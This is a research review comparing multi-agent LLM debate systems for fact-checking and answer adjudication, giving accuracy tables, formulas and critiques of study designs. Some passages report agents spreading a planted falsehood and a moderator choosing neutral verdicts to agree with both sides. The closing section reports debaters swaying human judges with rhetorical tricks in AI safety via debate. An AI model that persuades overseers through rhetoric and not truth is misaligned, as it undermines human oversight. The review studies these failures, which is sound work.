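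The system begins by splitting the claim into premises that would have to hold for it to be true. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced seven. One was that autopsies show no heart damage, which is reasonable. Another was that damage is no more common than in other viral infections, which isn't part of the claim. A third was that patients do have detectable signs of damage, which contradicts the claim. These mistakes matter because the premises guide the searches. Chowdhury and colleagues blame badly chosen premises for one run in which the system rejected too few false claims.

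Next, the program searches a collection of COVID-19 research abstracts. It runs one search for each premise, one for evidence in favour of the claim and one for evidence against it. A model scores each document from 0 to 1 for relevance, $r$, and credibility, $c$, and multiplies the scores to get a weight, $w = rc$. The program admits documents with a weight above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest. A highly relevant document ($r = 0.9$) of middling credibility ($c = 0.5$) gets a weight of 0.45, so it is marked as disputed rather than admitted. For the claim about heart damage, the program admitted 21 documents.

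The debate then starts. GPT-5-mini, as plaintiff, defends the claim, and DeepSeek-V3.2, as defence counsel, attacks it. Before each speech, the advocate names a gap in the evidence. The plaintiff wanted studies that compared heart damage in COVID-19 patients and other critically ill patients. A model acting as the court rewrote this as a search query, and the search added three documents. To keep out near-duplicates, the program represents each document $d$ as a list of numbers $e_d$ and computes

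$$\text{novelty}(d) = 1 - \max_{p \in P}\cos(e_d, e_p),$$

where $P$ is the set of documents already admitted. It rejects anything below 0.20.

The plaintiff argued that signs of heart damage appear in any severe illness, and that one comparison had found similar rates in patients with and without COVID-19. This shifted the question from whether heart damage accompanies COVID-19 to whether it is specific to the disease. The defence cited autopsies that had found dead heart muscle cells. The plaintiff then called an expert witness, another model told to act as a cardiologist, which sided with the defence. After the first round, the plaintiff still listed comparative studies as the most important evidence it lacked, so the search had not filled that gap. The court ended the debate in the third round.

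The advocates then exchanged roles and argued again from the original 21 documents. GPT-5-mini, which had called the signs of damage non-specific, now called one of them "a direct marker" of it. The advocates also used the same autopsies for both sides. A model that compared the two debates found no contradictions and scored their consistency at 8.5 out of 10, which raised the system's confidence in its verdict. But the score may show only that the models can argue either side fluently, an ability that Chowdhury and colleagues treat as a weakness in a lone model.

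Finally, three judges read the record of both debates, including the documents and the critics' scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B ruled the claim "not supported" and Hermes-3-405B ruled it "supported", so the system correctly rejected it by two votes to one. All three models had played other roles earlier in the case. Qwen had acted as the court, DeepSeek-R1 had written the premises, and Hermes had played the cardiologist, whose testimony contradicted its later ruling as a judge.

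### What each part of PROClaim is worth

The main test used 120 claims from Check-COVID, a collection of claims from news articles. The table shows the full system, versions with one part removed, and simpler alternatives. "Ordinary debate" has two advocates, one judge and retrieved documents.

| System | Accuracy | Correct verdicts (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| PROClaim | 81.7% | 98 |
| No new searches during the debate | 74.2% | 89 |
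| No exchange of roles | 77.5% | 93 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 94 |
| No self-criticism by the advocates | 80.8% | 97 |
| Ordinary debate | 71.7% | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, with retrieval | 80.0% | 96 |
| GPT-5-mini alone, with retrieval | 85.8% | 103 |

PROClaim beat ordinary debate by ten points, but GPT-5-mini, the model that played the plaintiff, did better alone than the full courtroom of models. PROClaim also used about 211,000 tokens per claim, eleven times as many as ordinary debate. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a single model leaves no record of opposing arguments for a person to inspect. They note that PROClaim was right in at least one of its three runs on 95.8% of claims, but picking the right run would require already knowing the correct verdict.

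New searches seem to be the most valuable part, though the version without them also lacked the rules for stopping early and was limited to three rounds instead of ten. Exchanging roles may also help by adding evidence, since the second debate is partly another round of searching. Without the exchange, the average number of documents per claim fell from 67.5 to 54.0.

All these differences are uncertain. The 81.7% comes from a majority vote over three complete runs, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0% separately. That spread of 16 points is larger than the drop in score from removing any part. The system also scored 72.0% on 100 health claims and 78.3% on 60 claims about Wikipedia articles, but with no other method for comparison.

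Without new searches, the judges agreed more with one another but were right less often. Their average agreement rose from 0.468 to 0.599, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret this as judges converging confidently on wrong verdicts because they had seen less evidence.

### Different tools for different agents

In *Tool-MAD* (2026), Jeong, Choi and colleagues gave each of two agents its own source. One searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other the web, and each receives three documents per round. The agents have no assigned sides, so the method is closer to open discussion than to a trial. After reading the other's answer, each agent may rewrite its query and search again. The discussion ends when both agents give the same verdict and their answers score high enough on relevance and on agreement with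 the documents. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides.

In one case, the agents had to check how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in during his career. Their first queries returned only single-season figures. A later query for the career total returned 1,860.

Jeong and colleagues compared Tool-MAD with MAD and MADKE on 200 claims from each of four collections, including AVeriTeC. In MAD, agents debate without documents, while MADKE searches once before the debate begins.

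| Average accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| MAD | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| MADKE | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from having documents at all, and Tool-MAD added three more points. With Llama, debate without documents was much worse than asking the model once, and Tool-MAD beat the single-search debate by 17.5 points.

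Using varied sources seems to have mattered more than searching repeatedly. When both agents used the same tool, average accuracy was about 63%, nearly eight points lower than when they used different tools. Letting agents rewrite their queries added 2.5 points on one collection, 2.0 and 1.0 on two others, and nothing on the fourth.

Searching the live web creates two problems for such tests. The search may return a fact-checker's article about the claim being tested, and Jeong and colleagues describe no step to exclude such pages. The answer key can also be out of date. In a case about the police chief of Fort Myers, the search found that he had recently died, while the key still marked the older claim as true.

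Neither PROClaim nor Tool-MAD has been compared with a single model given all the documents that the debate collected, which would separate the effect of search from the effect of argument. GPT-5-mini beat PROClaim with an average of 19.3 documents per claim, while the full PROClaim system used 67.5.

### Long answers

All these systems start from a single claim, but a chatbot's answer may contain dozens. In *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent called the clerk first splits a long answer into separate claims. A jury of agents with different professional roles searches for evidence on each claim and debates it, and a judge combines their views into a ruling of true or false. The system then calculates a score for the whole answer.

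Ning and colleagues compared MAD-Fact with SAFE and FIRE, which also check claims one at a time but use a single model as the checker. They report that MAD-Fact consistently did better than both on several tests of long answers. They also wrote LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 questions in Chinese, and used it with LongFact, an existing English set, to compare the factual accuracy of nine language models' answers.

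Splitting an answer into claims makes it easier to search for evidence, but a simple count of errors treats every claim as equally important. In one example, two answers about China's largest ethnic minority each contain one error, but one gets the population of the Zhuang people wrong and the other names the wrong people. Ning and colleagues therefore give central claims more weight. The example also shows that a ruling on an isolated claim has to take its wording literally. They mark the claim that the Zhuang population "exceeds 18 million" as false because the population exceeds 19 million, although a population above 19 million also exceeds 18 million.

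### Three roles and one set of documents

The main challenge to these systems comes from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), which tests what discussion adds when every agent is the same model and reads the same documents. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a given text supports a claim. One acts as a skeptic and looks for contradictions and gaps, another acts as an advocate and accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and the third acts as a domain expert and checks that the text covers every part of the claim. Each gives a verdict alone, then reads the others' arguments and may revise its verdict.

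A fixed set of rules combines the final verdicts. The program goes through them in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If a structural check settles the case, return that result.
2. If at least two agents say "supported", the verdict is "supported".
3. If at least two say "not supported", the verdict is "not supported".
4. If the input is unsuitable for judging, return "unjudgeable".
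5. If the vote is split and the skeptic objects, the verdict is "not supported".
6. Otherwise, abstain.

The skeptic's veto is the fifth rule, so it can't overturn a majority. If the advocate and the domain expert both say "supported", the second rule ends the process first. The veto matters only when no two agents agree, for example when the skeptic objects, the advocate accepts and the expert abstains.

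This order makes the panel less independent than it looks. The advocate and the domain expert tended to be wrong on the same claims, with correlations between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93 across six collections. The skeptic's errors were sometimes more distinct. On WiCE, a collection of claims from Wikipedia, their correlation with the advocate's errors was only 0.29. The advocate and the domain expert can therefore outvote the skeptic, the agent most likely to catch their shared mistakes.

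Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on 1,950 examples from six collections. The panel scored 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, which tests small changes of wording in Wikipedia claims, and 4.4 points lower on SciFact, which contains scientific claims. The differences on three other collections were inconclusive. Each item in the sixth collection joins four claims that must all be supported. The panel scored two points higher there, a statistically reliable difference, but its score of 50.5% was about what guessing would achieve, and it recognised only 3.8% of the fully supported items.

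The comparison can't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel didn't use the same model as the single-model baseline. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. When the panel was compared with a different single model, its gain on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3 points.

The panel's second-round arguments closely resembled its first-round ones, with a median distance of 0.068, where zero means nothing new, though a short correction could be decisive without changing that number much. The changes in accuracy looked like changes in how readily the system accepted claims. On VitaminC, the panel recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for the single model, and the two did about equally well on the unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to retrieved documents, the panel rejected more unsupported answers but also more supported ones.

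One result on WiCE favours discussion. Agents that could read the full record of the previous round reached 83.6%, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. All these agents used the same model and documents, so reading the arguments seems to have helped, perhaps by drawing attention to details some agents had missed. The study still gives good reason to doubt that extra roles provide extra opinions. Ji suggests trying different models or documents but tested neither. The advantage of mixed tools in Tool-MAD is some evidence that different documents help.

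### When the verdict should be "not enough evidence"

A fact-checking system needs a verdict for cases where its search fails. In AVeriTeC, "not enough evidence" is correct when the documents indicate that relevant evidence can't be found, or when they leave some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted. This verdict describes the evidence, so the claim may still be true. AVeriTeC has a separate verdict for claims that have conflicting evidence or mislead by selecting facts.

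One claim that He and colleagues tested was that Daniel Andrews, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. The debater for the claim pointed out that Andrews had encouraged foreign business and that Chinese owners held large water entitlements. The debater against it replied that this ownership did not prove Andrews had approved a sale. Both were relying on inference, since no document showed a sale or ruled one out, so the moderator correctly chose "not enough evidence". A single model and a majority vote had both rejected the claim.

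A moderator can also use this verdict to avoid choosing between two confident debaters. The untrained Llama moderator wrongly chose "not enough evidence" on 9.4% of the claims that deserved another verdict, compared with 4.5% for a single model. It wrongly chose the verdict for conflicting or selective evidence 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the single model. He and colleagues suggest that it chose these verdicts to agree with both sides. Training cut the two rates to 2.0% and 1.5%, but they don't measure how often the trained moderator still chose the neutral verdicts when they were right.

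Systems also conclude too early that there isn't enough evidence. After the first search about Mel Ott, that verdict fairly described the documents found but not the evidence available. Jeong and colleagues criticise MAD, which has no documents, for often falling back on this verdict. It may be justified for an agent that can't look anything up, even though it doesn't match the answer key.

In PROClaim, judges can rule a claim "inconclusive", but the program records that verdict as "supported". Chowdhury and colleagues compare this to the presumption of innocence. The comparison is poor, because courts acquit in doubtful cases to avoid punishing innocent people, while a reader who sees "supported" will think that evidence backs the claim. Under this rule, a claim that a new drug cures COVID-19 would be recorded as "supported" if nobody had studied the drug. The rule may also have raised the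 system's score, because Hermes often ruled true claims "inconclusive", and the test left out every claim for which "not enough evidence" was the right answer.

Ji, by contrast, counts claims without enough evidence as "not supported". That suits the narrower question of whether a particular text supports a claim, but it groups unproven claims with false ones. Ji also counts an abstention by the panel as an error, which rewards guessing. With a new skeptic prompt found by automatic search, the panel's accuracy on 120 examples rose from 53.3% to 59.2%. The new prompt told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to answer "not supported" instead of abstaining when support was missing. All seven additional correct answers were on examples where the panel had previously abstained. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested.

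MAD-Fact has no third verdict, so it must label every claim true or false even if its searches find nothing. A claim with no evidence either way could be labeled "supported" by PROClaim, "not supported" by Ji's panel, and either "true" or "false" by MAD-Fact, so the accuracy figures for these systems are not directly comparable.

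## What an adjudicator gains from the full transcript

Fact-checking systems also differ in how much of the debate they pass to the adjudicator. The fixed rules in Ji's panel use only the agents' final votes, while the three judges in PROClaim read both debates, the documents and the critics' scores. A longer record gives the adjudicator more information but takes more work to check.

### Five kinds of input

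In the earlier example, five agents split three to two over the claim about Hera and then all settled on "false". An adjudicator could receive any of the following records of their discussion.

| Input | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the agents split | Every reason for the split |
| Final statements | The reasons each agent gives at the end | Arguments and facts dropped along the way, and who changed sides |
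| Independent reasoning | How each agent reached its answer before reading the others | Objections and replies |
| Whole transcript | Objections, replies and changes of position, in order | Nothing, though the important passages may be hard to find |
| Transcript organised around disagreements | The conflicting passages, side by side | Whatever the sorting missed |

The answers alone would look like complete agreement, and all five final statements might explain that Hera was a goddess. The agents' independent reasoning could show that two of them had taken "god" to include goddesses. Only the transcript would show whether anybody answered that argument before the two agents dropped it. If nobody did, the adjudicator has reason to treat the result as three to two.

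### Facts that disappear between rounds

Agents drop facts as well as arguments, and *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many. Its method, DelibTrace, uses GPT-5 to break the background of a disputed question into short facts. GPT-5 also marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the answer or how people understand the question. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. The agents state their positions and then discuss the question for three rounds, while a model lists the facts in each new message.

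The questions came from 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas posted on Reddit, all cases where human readers disagreed about who was in the wrong. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent read what all the others wrote.

| Model and questions | Opening statements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100% | 79.0% | 60.1% | 46.5% |
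| GPT-4.1, news | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 100% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3, news | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 100% | 95.2% | 85.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

The largest loss, just over 72%, came from GPT-4.1 agents that discussed the news in a chain instead of all reading one another. Rewriting alone causes some of the loss, since GPT-4.1 agents that restated their positions for three rounds without any contact lost 19.2% of the critical news facts, compared with 67.8% when all the agents read one another.

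Wan and colleagues also report losses of 60.5% to 84.8% for individual agents, but that measure overstates how much the agents forget. It compares an agent's original facts $X$ with the facts $Y$ in its latest message by computing

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more from the others would score 4/8, as if it had lost half of what it knew. The group figures do not have this problem.

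All these losses are facts that the agents stop mentioning. Nearly every critical fact appears in the opening statements, so an adjudicator with the whole transcript could find it there. An adjudicator with only the final statements of a GPT-4.1 discussion about the news would see about a third of the critical facts, with no sign that the rest had ever come up.

The facts that survive a debate can be true and still mislead. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether someone who had only those facts would get a misleading picture of the question. The answer was yes for 31.0% of the dilemmas and 33.9% of the news stories after one round, and for 64.5% and 58.4% after three rounds. When they kept only the facts that every agent still mentioned, the rate was about 90% or higher from the first round on. The agents had started with different facts and so had few in common, which makes this higher rate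 less surprising.

GPT-5 performed most of the steps in this experiment, including selecting which facts counted as critical. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 77% of the time. Even a good summary leaves things out, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell harmful losses from useful compression.

They tried to show that the losses lead to wrong verdicts by choosing dilemmas that a single model judged correctly when it had the full background. Groups of agents got 19.2% of these wrong. But the selection guaranteed the single model a perfect score, so any other procedure could only match it or do worse. An adjudicator that read the complete discussions would have been a better comparison, since it would have had both the missing facts and the agents' arguments.

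Agents can keep disagreeing and still lose facts. When the researchers told agents to be stubborn, the final positions stayed much more varied, but the agents kept about as few facts as before. A group mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 59.8% of the critical news facts, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three OpenAI models. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3 or entirely of Qwen 3.5 kept more than the mixed group, so its advantage over the OpenAI group does not show that variety helps.

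A transcript also shows where a statement came from. In another test, Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a piece of misinformation to argue from. The false information appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents repeated it in their own conclusions. Without the transcript, an adjudicator might take those conclusions for independent confirmation instead of tracing every repetition back to one agent.

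The full transcript can also help explain why agents changed sides. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and how the agents communicated, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. A group may therefore move towards its model's usual opinion without any new evidence. An adjudicator could look at the message just before each change and check whether it contained a reason.

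### What a critic and its rebuttals add

DelibTrace measures what the transcript contains, but that content helps only if adjudicators use it. Elasky and colleagues tested this by varying what the judge read. The judge always saw a problem and a solution written by a stronger model, the proposer, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In the barest condition it saw nothing else. In consultancy it also read the proposer's defence of the solution. In "opening-only" debate it read the solution and a critic's first assessment, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. In full debate it read that assessment and further speeches by both sides.

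The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how often the judge's verdict was wrong. The number of problems varies a little between conditions, most for the smallest pair, whose consultancy run covered 1,138 tasks.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
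| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

In the first three pairs, the critic's opening speech cut the error rate by 10 to 17 points, while the later speeches changed it by less than one point. On the averaged F1 score that the researchers prefer, full debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points in these pairs. It made no reliable difference in the other two (1.4 and −0.2 points).

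The rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. Adding them altered one of 120 verdicts for Gemini, seven of 119 for Opus and 36 of 976 for the larger Qwen pair. The smallest judge changed its verdicts more often. After reading the rebuttals, it switched from rejecting a solution to accepting it 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times, but it was no more accurate overall. Full debate used about twice as many tokens as the opening-only version.

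The proposer's defence, by contrast, mainly made judges more willing to accept a solution. With the solution alone, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected a correct solution on 21.0% of the puzzles and wrongly accepted an incorrect one on 16.0%. After it read the defence, those rates were 2.5% and 27.7%. When it read the critic's opening instead, they were 0.8% and 19.2%. Both helped the judge recognise correct solutions, but it accepted fewer incorrect ones after reading the critic's opening than after reading the defence.

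The later speeches added little on average, but some contained what the judge needed. In one puzzle, the proposer built its output from copies and mirror images of the input grid, so the original input appeared twice. The critic objected to the duplicate and then abandoned the objection. The judge went back to it, found that every worked example contained the input only once, and correctly rejected the solution. A judge that read only the closing statements would not have seen the objection.

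In a programming task, gpt-oss-120B's code printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The critic raised this decisive case in its last speech, although it misstated the code's output. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, had the full transcript but incorrectly wrote that the code had a special rule for zero, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues think this kind of failure explains why debate made no difference for two of the pairs. A model reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own. gpt-oss-20B had checked in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution, but in only 16% when it could also read the critic's opening. In the rest of those cases, it mostly repeated what the debaters had claimed. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of cases under every condition. No human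 verified these labels, but a few labelling mistakes could not explain such a large drop.

The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judges had little to gain from them. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge may have gained mainly by adopting a better model's verdict. A condition in which the judge learned only whether the critic agreed would have shown how much the critic's reasons contributed.

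The benefit also shrinks as the judge improves. When the researchers replaced the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the 122B model that had played the critic, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Nearly all of the drop came from better judgements in consultancy. A simpler prompt for the original judge cut the lead to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate for this pair.

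All this applies to problems where the judge already has the information it needs and a program can check the solution. Later rounds should matter more when they bring in new information, as the searches during PROClaim's debates seem to have done.

### When overriding the majority pays

An adjudicator that reads the reasoning of several agents can override the majority and choose an answer that fewer of them support. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and gave all three reasoning traces to a judge model. On the questions where the agents disagreed, the judge overrode the vote 45.7% of the time, and 29.8% of its overrides were right.

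That sounds terrible, but it isn't enough to tell whether the judge did harm. Let $o$ be the share of contested questions on which an adjudicator overrides the vote. Of those overrides, let $f$ be the share that replace a wrong answer with a right one, and $s$ the share that replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy on the contested questions then changes by

$$o\,(f - s).$$

Overriding raises accuracy only if $f$ is greater than $s$, meaning that the adjudicator switches to right answers more often than it abandons them. If a claim can only be true or false, every override either fixes a verdict or spoils one, so more than half of the adjudicator's overrides must be right. On an open question such as "Who wrote this song?", the old and new answers may both be wrong. An adjudicator can then be wrong in most of its overrides and still raise accuracy, as long as it seldom abandons a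 right answer.

The judge of the TriviaQA traces did not meet this condition, and its overrides lowered accuracy from 59.87% to 58.53%. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of questions for TriviaQA and for about 2,400 questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts from supplied texts. The table includes two versions of AgentAuditor, the adjudicator that Yang and colleagues designed to do better.

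| Adjudicator | TriviaQA: fixed | Spoiled | Net | MuSiQue: fixed | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with whole traces | 152 | 192 | −40 | 147 | 131 | +16 |
| AgentAuditor, prompted only | 105 | 73 | +32 | 124 | 63 | +61 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 136 | 31 | +105 | 186 | 80 | +106 |

The judge fixed more wrong TriviaQA answers than either version of AgentAuditor. It lost because it spoiled far more right ones. The prompted AgentAuditor was right in 28.4% of its TriviaQA overrides, slightly less often than the judge, and still improved on the vote. So the share of overrides that turn out right, the figure that papers tend to report, can rank two adjudicators in the wrong order. (The judge's right overrides outnumber the answers it fixed, apparently because swapping one correct wording for another also counted as an override.)

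Whether an adjudicator should override the majority also depends on how often the majority is wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the judge kept 89.6% of correct majority answers and rescued 6.7% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. At those rates, overriding breaks even only if there are about three such cases for every two correct majorities. AgentAuditor kept 97.28% and rescued 65.35%, so it breaks even with one such case for every 24 correct majorities.

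### Ruling where the reasoning diverges

AgentAuditor works from the same traces as the judge but organises them first. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a tree. It represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers, which it compares with the lists for steps that other agents took at the same point. If the closest match is similar enough, the program merges the two steps; otherwise it starts a new branch. Agents that reason alike therefore share a path until one of them takes a different step.

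At each fork, the adjudicator receives the question, the agents' most recent shared steps and the next few steps on every branch. It chooses the branch with the soundest arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then follows it to the next fork. An optional setting keeps several branches, so that one early mistake can't permanently eliminate the right answer.

One of the paper's examples is a problem about pizza. Six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni, and a cheese pizza has 12 slices while a pepperoni has eight. The correct calculation keeps the two kinds separate:

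$$\frac{6 \times 6}{12} + \frac{6 \times 4}{8} = 3 + 3 = 6.$$

One agent added six and four to get ten slices per friend, which made it impossible to convert the slices back into pizzas of different sizes. Another multiplied by seven because it counted Kate, who isn't among the eaters listed in the problem. Each solution reads smoothly from start to finish, but where the solutions diverge, the adjudicator sees "ten slices per friend" beside "36 cheese slices and 24 pepperoni slices", which makes the mistake much easier to spot.

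The trained version also learned from earlier forks where one branch led to the known right answer and another to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues balanced these examples so that siding with the larger group would not reliably give the right answer. The adjudicator is still given the number of agents that took each branch, with a note that the distribution of answers is only a hint.

In the main experiments, small open models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions under four arrangements for working together. Averaged over four tests, majority voting scored between 56.0% and 56.7%, a judge that read the complete traces scored between 55.5% and 56.2%, and AgentAuditor scored between 58.8% and 59.9%. AgentAuditor used fewer tokens per question than the judge (973 compared with 1,762) because it didn't have to read every trace in full.

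Part of this advantage comes from training, which the judge did not have. The prompted version of AgentAuditor, which is the fairer comparison, beat the judge by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 1.9 on MuSiQue. Training added the same amounts again, so organising the traces accounts for about half of AgentAuditor's lead over the judge on these two tests.

The tree can also contain errors before the adjudicator sees it. Two steps that differ only in a number may look similar enough to merge, which would hide the disagreement that matters. Two agents that do the same calculations in a different order may end up on separate branches even though they agree. Replacing the step-splitting method changed the results only slightly, but that doesn't rule out either problem.

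An adjudicator that chooses among the agents' answers cannot be right when every agent is wrong. Such cases made up 76.2% of voting's errors on TriviaQA and 83.1% on MuSiQue. Even a perfect adjudicator would have reached only about 69% accuracy on TriviaQA, where the trained AgentAuditor reached 63.4%. Better agents also leave fewer errors for an adjudicator to correct. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor improved on voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points when the agents were copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, which is far weaker than current frontier models.

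### Full transcripts before a jury

Several adjudicators together may notice what one would miss in a long transcript. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system based on this idea. The system compares two chatbot answers to the same question and tries to pick the one people preferred, so its accuracy measures agreement with human preferences rather than whether a claim is true. Advocates argue for each answer, and a judge scores their arguments and gives feedback. A program then compiles an anonymous transcript of everything, including the judge's scores, and five jurors read it separately and vote.

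All the jurors are copies of GPT-4-Turbo with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. The table shows how the number of jurors and their personas affected agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions.

| Adjudicator | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One judge, no debate | 72.5% |
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
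| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

The first two rows are identical, and so are their scores on a second measure that corrects for chance agreement. Either Harrasse and colleagues reused the single judge's result, or a lone juror gained nothing from reading the debate. Either way, the improvement in their experiments is attributable to the number of jurors and their personas, and the experiments provide no evidence that the transcript helped. Although 94% of the jurors' written reasons referred to the transcript, a juror can cite an argument without having needed it to reach the verdict.

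Jurors who read the judge's scores are also less independent than their separate votes suggest. A cleaner design would show them the arguments but withhold the scores until they had voted, which would also keep the judge's score as an independent tie-breaker.

In the short form of D3, three advocates per side write one round of arguments. In the long form, one advocate per side argues for up to five rounds. The long form reached 86.3%, only 1.2 points more than the short form, and used about 50% more tokens. Because the number of advocates also changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra rounds, but the small gain is similar to what Elasky and colleagues found for rebuttals.

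The long form also has a stopping rule, which ends the debate when the gap between the two sides' scores stops changing or the debate reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. In 1,200 debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and the rule used 40% fewer tokens than five full rounds would have. Continuing the debates past the stopping point changed 6% of the verdicts, which shows that the scores had mostly settled, but not that the verdicts were correct.

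A program can also save money by polling jurors one at a time and stopping once a majority agrees. On a panel of five, three matching votes decide the verdict, so stopping there doesn't change it. If each juror independently had an 80% chance of favouring the same side, the program would need 3.6 votes on average instead of five. Stopping after two matching votes would save more but would sometimes give a different verdict from the full panel.

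### Keeping the record and choosing what to read

The best results so far come from adjudicators that read selected material. A critic's opening helped judges as much as a full debate, and AgentAuditor did better with a few steps around each fork than a judge did with complete traces. These experiments used problems with checkable answers, and the critic's opening usually contained the decisive point. When the relevant facts are scattered across a discussion, as in DelibTrace, a single agent's opening would leave many of them out.

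If an adjudicator can read only one round, the opening statements are a better choice than the closing arguments. In the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied, the closing arguments omitted between a fifth and three quarters of the critical facts. A program could show the closing arguments in random order to keep an adjudicator from favouring whichever side spoke last, but this would hide who had answered whom.

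A system can also call the adjudicator only when the vote is tied. The adjudicator then cannot overturn a correct majority, and it only has to do better than choosing between the tied answers at random. This suits a weak adjudicator like the judge in the TriviaQA experiment. With one as reliable as AgentAuditor was on GSM8K, this restriction would lose most of the benefit, because the adjudicator could never correct a wrong majority.

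The full transcript is necessary even if no adjudicator reads all of it. A program has to search it to find where the debaters disagree, and an adjudicator has to consult it to check whether an objection was answered or where a repeated claim began. A sensible design would show the adjudicator the points of disagreement first and let it look up anything else in the transcript. To test that design, researchers would need to give the same adjudicator the same debates in three forms (closing statements, selected disagreements and the complete transcript) and count how many verdicts each form corrected and how many it made wrong.

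## How a transcript can mislead an adjudicator

A longer transcript gives an adjudicator more evidence, but also more rhetoric, more facts to check and more places where a mistake could go unnoticed. Reading more doesn't always help. Gemma-3-4B did worse after reading debates than before, and the judge of the TriviaQA traces did worse than a plain vote.

The way an advocate presents an argument can sway an adjudicator, whatever the argument's content. An adjudicator that checks only a few facts can draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Some flawed arguments are also so large that neither the adjudicator nor the advocates can find the flaw. A more careful adjudicator might avoid the first two problems, but not the last.

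### Rhetoric before human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical techniques could win debates before human judges. Their preregistered main hypothesis was that verdicts would shift towards the side using a technique. They also asked whether each technique worked on its own and whether some worked better than others.

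The techniques targeted four biases: giving too much weight to whatever information comes first (anchoring), mistaking jargon for expertise, overlooking logical fallacies, and preferring longer arguments (verbosity).

The debates were about four short detective stories that the judges had not read. One advocate accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In four debates neither advocate used a technique, and in 64 one did. In half of those 64, it was the advocate accusing the culprit. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for choosing the culprit.

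| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker used a technique | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used a technique | 149 | 49.7% |

The main result is a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between the last two rows, so moving the technique from one side to the other changed the verdicts of about 17 judges in 100.

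First speakers who used a technique did slightly worse than first speakers in the plain debates, and only second speakers did better by using one. This may be chance, since the figure for plain debates has a margin of error of about ten points. But it means the study is better evidence that these techniques affect verdicts than of how much a particular speaker gains by using one.

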